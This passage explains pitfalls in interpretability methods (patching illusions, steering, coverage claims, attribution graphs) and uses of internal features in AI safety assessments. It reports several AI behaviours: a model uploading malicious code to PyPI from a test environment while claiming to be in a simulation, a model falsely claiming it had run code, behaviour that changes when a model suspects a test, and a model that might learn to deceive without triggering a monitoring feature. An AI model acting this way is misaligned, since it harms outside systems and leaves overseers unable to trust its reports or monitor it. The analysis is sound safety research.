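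Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the signal. Let the first input be 1 and the second be 5, and patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activity extends $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ on the first input and $5/\sqrt{2}$ on the second, so the patch adds

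$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = (2, 2, 0)$$

The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the right answer for the second input, as if $v$ carried the signal, but $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch used a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, to push $h_2$ to a value it never normally has.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching along it cut the right name's logit lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, whereas patching the layer's entire activity increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the rest of the model, patching cut the lead by only 13.5%.

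Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as part of how a network represents information, and argue that the test of removing the ignored part also rejects good directions. In the small network, patching along $h_3$ alone correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. They calculate that patching without the ignored part of that direction would give an output of only 1.8.

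Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues get 1.8 by using the shortened direction without rescaling it. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, so both directions fail the test. If the shortened directions are first scaled back to length 1, both give 5 and pass. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this example, which supports the reply's broader point. Makelov and colleagues also say that the distinction is artificial in such a small network.

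Wu and colleagues add that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. But a patch can have a real effect on the logits without changing the answer. The layer as a whole doesn't have this effect on these sentences, whatever the effect is called. That comparison is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on the disputed test.

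*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes that comparison as a general check. For small changes, the effects of patching parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one direction has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2, which normally offsets part of the direction's effect. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, patching a trained direction just before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding a larger effect. The check can still miss an illusion, as it does in the three-number network, where the illusory direction and the whole both give 5.

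SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so SAE features should be less prone to this problem than directions trained to change an answer. But a researcher who steers thousands of features and keeps those with the largest effects is also selecting for the effect.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to see how often trained directions use them. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts. On a pronoun task, when a pathway pushed later neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the trained directions' successes came mostly from that pathway. On a grammar task, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%.

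In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on later neurons being outside their normal range. The same test caught 80 to 94% of the successes that depended on planted pathways using out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations of normal values, so the low rate in unmodified models is reassuring only about the first kind of hidden pathway.

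### General damage

Strong steering can damage a model's writing in ways that look like a specific effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered up a feature labeled "metaphysical questions" in a Qwen model. At the highest strength, 88.9% of the texts were word loops or nonsense. Only 1.4% used philosophical vocabulary, which made the feature appear to suppress the topic.

Standard checks for degenerate text, which flag very short texts and words repeated many times in a row, can miss subtler damage. They flagged none of the 96 texts generated while steering another Qwen feature, but only 12 of those texts had a normally varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

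Steering with a random direction often produces some effect. Danilov and colleagues put 50 random directions per layer through their steering test, at strengths drawn from those of the real features, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed in the three layers. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a feature does anything special. The kind of effect is more informative, since 15 to 25% of the real features that passed had literary effects, compared with at most 3% of the random directions.

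None of the random directions made the model behave more like the assistant, which is one of the study's central effects. Only 15 of the 529 real features did so. If random directions had this effect at the same rate as real features in each layer, the chance of finding none would still be about 3%.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a concept from features that produce it. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is the increase, when they steer the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", in

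$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In a sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. A feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it hard made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

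A feature with a low input score can still have its steered effect in normal use. For example, a feature that fires on "her long" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of zero, even though it normally does exactly what steering suggests. The output score predicts which features will steer well, but it doesn't show which ones the model uses, because it comes from steering at ten times the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt.

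Output scores are useful for choosing features to steer with. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues discarded features with output scores below 0.1. The average result rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high as in their own run without the filter. The nearly threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it.

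### Checking a steering result

The first precaution is to set the feature to a value it has on real texts, instead of adding a multiple of its peak. Its combination with other features may still be unusual, and the distance between the altered activity and normal activity is a poor guide. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that successes through planted pathways were closer to normal activity than genuine successes were. A better test was to hold later neurons within their ranges in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well unless the pathway used normal values in unusual combinations.

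Random directions of equal length should go through the same test, with the same rule for what counts as an effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares directions derived from contrasting examples of a behaviour with three controls: directions of the same length, directions derived after shuffling the examples' labels, and directions that change the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The third control is stricter than matching length alone, because directions of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero.

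Researchers should also look for side effects on unrelated tasks and in several contexts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a small network in which an intervention has no effect in one context but changes the answer in another.

Finally, steering results should be consistent with ablation results. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and removing it lowers a logit by 0.6. If the effect is roughly proportional, raising the activation to 6 should raise the logit by about 0.6. A rise of 5 would suggest that steering is doing something the feature doesn't do at its normal strength. If removing the feature and its likely duplicates at every position doesn't change the behaviour on texts where the feature fires, there is little reason to think the model normally uses the feature for that behaviour.

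Steering can also fail for a feature the model does use. The effects Hoang and colleagues measured varied so much with context that steering a feature that helps with copying may produce no consistent behaviour, even if removing the feature ruins the copying.

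## Stating how much of a model has been interpreted

A claim that researchers have interpreted some share of a model depends on what they count. There are five common choices.

| What is counted | How to calculate the share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Features with labels | Labelled features divided by all features in the dictionary | Whether the model uses the features, and anything the dictionary misses |
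| Variation reproduced | One minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variation in activity | Small variations that have large effects on the output |
| Performance kept | How little the model's loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activity | Whether anyone understands the features that keep the loss low |
| Causal effect | Effect that passes through interpreted features divided by the total effect | Other texts, and effects that duplicates or compensation hide |
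| Behaviours explained | Prompts or tasks with a tested explanation divided by all those tried | Behaviours that nobody tried |

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats splitting a model into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions as separate steps. Measures based on variation and performance assess how well the split worked, while measures based on labels assess how much of it people have described. A dictionary can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

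### From labelled features to tested ones

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, and 6,000 of them have acceptable labels. The researchers could report that they have interpreted 60% of the features. They then draw 500 of the labelled features at random and ablate each one on a fixed set of texts. In 100 cases the effect is larger than that of matched controls. The share is 20%, with a 95% interval of

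$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{500}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.035$$

or about 16.5% to 23.5%. If the sample is typical, about 1,200 of the 6,000 labelled features would pass the test on those texts (990 to 1,410, using the ends of the interval). That is 12% of the dictionary.

The true share could be higher, because nobody tested the 4,000 features without labels. If 20% of them would also pass, the total rises from 12% to 20%. The test also makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 5% of features that do nothing and detects only half of those that matter. If $s$ is the share of labelled features that matter, then

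$$0.5\,s + 0.05\,(1 - s) = 0.20$$

which gives $s = 1/3$, or 2,000 labelled features. About 17 of the 100 features that passed would be false alarms, and the test would have missed about 83 that matter.

None of these figures includes what the dictionary misses. If the SAE reproduces 80% of the variation in the model's activity, multiplying 12% by 0.8 still doesn't give the share of the model that has been interpreted. The 12% is a share of features, and a few features may account for more of the variation than thousands of others.

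The first figure, 60%, can also overstate how much has been interpreted, because many features can share one label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability: When One Explanation Describes Many Features* (2026) concerns this problem. If 40 features share the label "mentions of colours", they add 40 to the count of labelled features, but the label doesn't explain how they differ.

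### Checking more text

A total also grows with the number of places researchers look. ENCODE's 80% counted any signal in any cell type, and a rule like that can turn rare activity into a large total. Suppose every region of a genome has a 1% chance of being active in each of 147 cell types, independently. The share active in at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{147} \approx 0.77$$

although 99% of regions are inactive in any given cell type. Real cell types are not independent, so real totals grow more slowly.

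The same thing happens when researchers check features over more text. Suppose each feature in a dictionary fires by accident on one text in 10,000. With no change to the model or the dictionary, about 10% of the features will have fired after 1,000 texts, 63% after 10,000, and nearly all after 100,000.

The number of features that pass an ablation test on at least one task also grows as more tasks are tested, because each extra task gives a useless feature another chance to pass. Researchers should correct for the number of tasks, report the share of features that matter on a typical task, and show how the total grows as tasks are added.

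### Variation and performance

The share of variation reproduced can be very high even when an SAE has missed a lot. In an extreme case reported in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variation in the model's activity. Almost all of that variation lies along one direction, which comes from a few unusually large values in the model's vectors. Outside that direction, the SAEs failed to reproduce 33.0% of the variation.

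If $w$ is the share of variation along the dominant direction, the unexplained share is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

For this model $1 - w$ is about 0.0011, and the SAEs made almost no error along the dominant direction, so the total error is about $0.0011 \times 0.33$, or 0.04%. The large values along the dominant direction can be mostly independent of the input, so much of what distinguishes one text from another is probably in the other 0.11%. Training the SAEs with the dominant direction removed, and adding it back afterwards, cut the error in the rest by about a third, but the gains in the other models tested were under 5%.

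When researchers measure performance instead, they often report the "loss recovered", which compares running the model on the SAE's output with setting the activity to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activity, and 10 when the activity is set to zero. The loss recovered is $7.8/8.0 = 97.5\%$. However, setting the activity to zero makes the model perform so badly that almost any reasonable reconstruction will score well by comparison.

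*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed estimating how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. For the SAEs of the time, the estimate was less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original model's training compute, even with an SAE at only one layer. The SAE researcher Leo Gao basically agreed and said that loss recovered "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda added that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

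The made-up model shows why the two measures differ so much. Let its loss be $1.7 + kC^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is training compute and $k$ is a constant. The part of the loss that compute can reduce is 0.3 for the original model and 0.5 with the SAE, so the equivalent share of compute is

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 0.03$$

On this curve, a model run with an SAE that recovers 97.5% of the loss performs like one trained with 3% of the compute. The SAE may still have captured many of the model's features, since neither the loss recovered nor the equivalent compute measures the share of features captured.

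The result also depends on how much of the output has to match. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model, for each size of part, that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens. Researchers who check only the most likely token could therefore think they have captured the model's computation when they have left out most of what affects the less likely tokens.

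### Figures for neurons

Some of the highest recent figures come from Goodfire, an interpretability company that now argues for studying neurons directly, without an SAE. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report several measures for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
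- Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When a language model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.

The 2.9% rise in loss may be more serious than it sounds, since on the made-up curve above, such a rise from a loss of 2.0 is equivalent to losing about two-thirds of the training compute. The 95% comes from an easy comparison, because a vague description such as "sport" is enough to separate football articles from random text. The 73% is the most useful figure for judging an explanation, because a description gets credit only for predicting activity that affects the model. This figure applies to strong activations, where the researchers also found that neurons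 have most of their influence.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), a Goodfire essay presented as a working hypothesis, counts neuron poles, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

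Better tools and newer models may explain much of the increase from 1.7%, but the criteria also changed. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. In small samples that counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

Another objection is that the Goodfire results may depend on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. One reason to interpret models is to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so high coverage of ordinary text could still leave out the cases that matter most.

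### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead a model to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the outputs of all the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model.
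2. For the chosen prompt, add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", and hold attention at the pattern it had in the original model.
3. Calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output.

After the second step, the output matches the original model's exactly, however poor the transcoder is, because the error nodes supply everything it missed. The replacement model without these corrections is a better test. For an 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. The reconstruction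 error averaged about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a transcoder with 30 million features.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features alone. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

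Errors build up along a path, which helps explain why the replacement scores are lower. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, 64% of the influence on a two-step path passes through features alone, compared with 41% on a four-step path. In another example, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may leave out steps that the original model takes.

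Making a graph readable also costs coverage. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt about an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers simplify their diagrams further for publication by leaving out some nodes, such as features for "this is a math problem". They don't measure how much the final diagrams cover.

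A complete graph could still misrepresent the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of disturbing the same features in the original model and the replacement model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged much more over further layers. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating features in the original model.

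Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They say it gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This is the judgement of the people who built the tool, and they note that it is difficult to quantify. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours.

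The method fails more on some kinds of prompt than others, so explaining a quarter of the prompts tried doesn't mean explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. (Anthropic later extended the method to attention.) When a prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

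The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

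### Missing and interchangeable features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues could predict much of an SAE's reconstruction error from the model's activity using only a linear formula, so the error isn't just random noise. Some of this predictable error may come from the SAE underestimating features it has already found, and some may be structure that the dictionary doesn't contain.

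A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal features that a smaller one lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues inserted features from large SAEs into smaller ones. Some only replaced similar features, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The features of large SAEs weren't basic units either. When the researchers trained another SAE on the directions of an SAE's features, it split one for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

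More features don't necessarily give researchers the unit they want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The training texts also matter. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an SAE is less reliable at recovering concepts that are absent or very rare in the activity used for training. Adding features wouldn't fix this without adding suitable texts.

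Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Important features can recur less often than others. In five models where one direction dominates the activity, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

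The SAEs in those models rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features each time. Training on the rest of the activity raised the share of recurring top-50 features to between 73% and 99.5%, but the share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. A statement such as "these 50 features account for most of the measured effect" can therefore be true of one dictionary but not of another trained on the same language model.

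### What a partial map is good for

An incomplete interpretation of a model can still be useful. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its attribution graph suggested an intermediate step about Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a Texas step on this prompt, even though the transcoder missed many features. Missed features do undermine a claim that a model has no feature for something dangerous, because that feature could be among them.

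Two large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. That team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour, and on new ways of describing what models do. For such work, solving the problem at hand matters more than the share of features with labels.

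### Wording a claim

An honest claim names the thing counted, the total it is a share of, and the texts. It should also refer to the features that an SAE found, not to "the model's features". As Joshi and colleagues put it, an SAE's training supports the claim that it describes a basis, without showing that the basis is unique. For the example with 10,000 features, and with invented figures for the SAE's accuracy, the researchers could write:

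> We trained one SAE with 10,000 features on layer 20. On a held-out sample of web text, it reproduced 80% of the variation in the layer's activity, and replacing that activity with the SAE's output raised the model's loss from 2.0 to 2.2. A language model wrote acceptable labels for 6,000 features. We ablated 500 of these, chosen at random, on 2,000 passages of web text, and 100 of them (20%, 95% interval 16.5% to 23.5%) changed the output more than matched controls did. We estimate that about 1,200 labelled features, or 12% of all the SAE's features, would pass the same test. We did not test the unlabelled features, other layers, other kinds of text, or the activity that the SAE failed to reproduce.

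## Using active features as evidence in safety assessments

AI developers test new models for behaviour such as deception and publish the results in system cards. Some system cards now include evidence from a model's internal activity, because its written output may not show everything that influences its answers. An active feature labelled "deception" or "this is a test" does not by itself show that the model was deceiving someone or suspected a test, and the absence of such a feature does not rule out either.

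Assessors need causal evidence to conclude that an active feature influenced a model's behavior. A "deception" feature might fire because the model is reading about a fraud or refusing to take part in one. Even if a model represents that it is being tested, it might have behaved the same way without that information.

The second conclusion requires coverage. Let $D$ mean that the model was deceiving someone, $c$ the chance that the feature fires when it is, and $a$ the chance that it fires when it isn't. If the feature stays silent, then

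$$P(D \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{(1-c)\,P(D)}{(1-c)\,P(D) + (1-a)\,(1-P(D))}$$

Suppose the prior probability of deception is 10%, and the feature is active in 2% of cases without deception ($a$). If it is active in 95% of cases with deception ($c$), finding it inactive lowers the probability of deception to 0.6%. If $c$ is 50%, the probability falls only to 5.4%. Measuring $c$ requires a collection of known deceptions, and the result may not apply to kinds of deception missing from the collection.

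### Test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

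The scoring rule refers to the model's choices, but readouts alone can't show what the model would have chosen if it hadn't suspected a test. Cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A quick experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can differ a lot between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards.

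Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the share of transcripts with high scores for test awareness rose by 8 percentage points, while the effect of announcing a test rose from 4 points to 27. How often a model represents a test may therefore be a poor guide to how much that representation affects its behaviour. The experiment is very tentative, as peralice says, and the line announcing the test may have worked as a hint to behave well, which is different from a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

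### The cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements as evidence of what its models believed, but later said its claims had been too strong.

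The researchers then examined the models' activity with two tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the first, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One part of an NLA describes an activity vector in words, and another rebuilds the vector from the description. The second tool, the template lens, measures how closely a vector resembles the average activity before a given word, such as "perhaps". Neither tool uses SAE features, but the same questions apply to their results.

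| Text examined | Internal signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's sentences calling the environment simulated | Words of doubt (template lens) | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5's actions that referred to a simulation | "This is real" (NLA) | 44 of 234 | None given |
| Mythos 5's answers calling its actions harmless | Rationalisation (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 | None given |
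| A second model's answers that it would stop if its target were real, after which it continued | Rationalisation (NLA) | 10 of 210 | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

If the matched control is fair, about 70% of the signs of doubt in the first row would have appeared anyway. Anthropic points out that the rationalisation signals, such as the NLA description "building a justification for continuing", may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

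The comparison in the last row could help rule this out, but it may be too small. The second model, an internal research model, said in 225 answers that it would not attack a real target, and it continued with its task in 210 of them. If the comparison group was the other 15 answers, and the signal were equally common there, the chance of finding it in none of them would be about 48%. A 95% chance of finding it at least once would require about 62 answers. Anthropic considers the evidence from Mythos 5's activity inconclusive on its own, though weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

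Anthropic learned more about causes by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from the point of each edit. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

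These results weaken any argument that infers the model's motives from the "this is real" signals. Even if the NLA was accurate and Mythos 5 represented the internet as real during those 44 actions, that representation may not have influenced what it did.

The internal research model responded differently. In the original incident, it stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. When they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, this rose to 100%, compared with 14% for a neutral statement and 0% for a statement that the internet was simulated. The statements about its surroundings clearly affected what the model did next. But the researchers changed only the text, so testing the internal signals themselves would still require ablation or steering.

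Anthropic also reports that, apart from rationalisation at one point, its tools found no evidence in the internal research model's reasoning that the model was deliberately withholding doubts. This would be reassuring only if the tools usually detect withheld doubts when they exist.

### Earlier system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes an investigator based on Claude that used an NLA to look for differences between a model's internal activity and its words. In one transcript, the model had no way to run code but claimed that in its runs, a new version of a game-playing program "wins decisively". According to the NLA's description, the model had never run the program.

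The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The readout may not show that the model knew this. The conversation already contained the information that no test had taken place, so an NLA might recover it from the model's activity whether or not the model used it when writing the claim.

The card also lists cases where the readouts suggested that the model suspected a test. In some it behaved well, and in others it complied with a request it should have refused. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common these patterns are in the released model. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in the transcripts.

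Anthropic's June 2026 summary of its Mythos 5 assessment says that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. For Claude Sonnet 5, also in June, Anthropic reported separately on what the model represented and how that affected its behaviour. Based on its activity, the model appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but test awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. This way of reporting the evidence is clearer because readers can see that recognising a test doesn't imply behaving differently in it.

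### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during the model's training. These features fired on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. In 2025, when Anthropic researchers used steering to suppress the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

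The first conclusion requires this kind of evidence. If the increase is specific to these features, the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and the test underestimates how often it would misbehave if it had not.

Showing that the effect is specific to the feature requires the usual comparison with random directions. The drop in the model's stated suspicion that it is being tested is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could still represent the test elsewhere in its activations without mentioning it.

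### DeepMind's comparison with probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had worked better in that experiment than more complex methods.

In DeepMind's own tests in 2025, ordinary probes, a simpler method, also detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAEs did. The team published this as a negative result for SAEs.

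The comparison tested detection, so it doesn't show whether the SAE features had a causal role. Probes also have an advantage at detection because researchers train them on labelled examples of what they want to detect, while an SAE is trained only to reconstruct the model's activations from a small number of active features. If information about harmful intent is spread over many features, or partly lost in the reconstruction error, a detector that uses a few features will miss some of it.

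One argument for keeping SAEs is that they can suggest things to look for before anyone has collected examples. Anthropic still used them in 2026. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline identified features for deception, test awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), then used them to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that Anthropic used gradients to identify causally important features. Gradients help researchers choose which features to ablate, but they can misestimate the effect of removing a feature completely.

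### Features as warning lights

A feature can be useful for monitoring even if it has no causal role. A rash helps doctors recognise measles, although hiding the rash wouldn't cure the disease. In a model, some earlier computation might both activate a "deception" feature and lead to a deceptive answer. The feature would then predict deception even though ablating it wouldn't change the answer.

A feature used as a warning sign needs a known detection rate and false alarm rate. Anthropic found NLA readouts of test awareness in test transcripts even when the model almost never mentioned a test, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The readouts evidently respond to something that differs between tests and normal use, which might be the model's suspicion that it is being tested or just the artificial style of the tests. Checking the readouts on real conversations that happen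 to look like tests would help distinguish these explanations.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. If one transcript in 100 is deceptive, about 48% of the alarms are correct, but if one in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than 1% are correct. The feature could still save a lot of work by picking out transcripts for people to read, but an alarm alone wouldn't be good evidence against the model.

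The larger danger is that the behaviour can occur without the feature activating. People with weakened immune systems can have measles without a rash, so a doctor who relied on the rash would miss these cases. Similarly, a feature that tracks deception in emails may depend on the vocabulary of scams and not activate when the model misreports the results of a coding task. Further training can also change how the feature relates to the behaviour. For example, if developers penalised the model whenever the feature activated, the model might learn to deceive without activating it.

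A feature with a demonstrated causal role is a safer choice for a warning signal, because the behaviour depends on it, at least in the conditions that researchers tested. The signal could still miss some cases, since the model may be able to produce the same behaviour without that feature. Whether or not the feature's causal role has been demonstrated, the signal needs new tests on known cases of the behaviour whenever the model or its tasks change.

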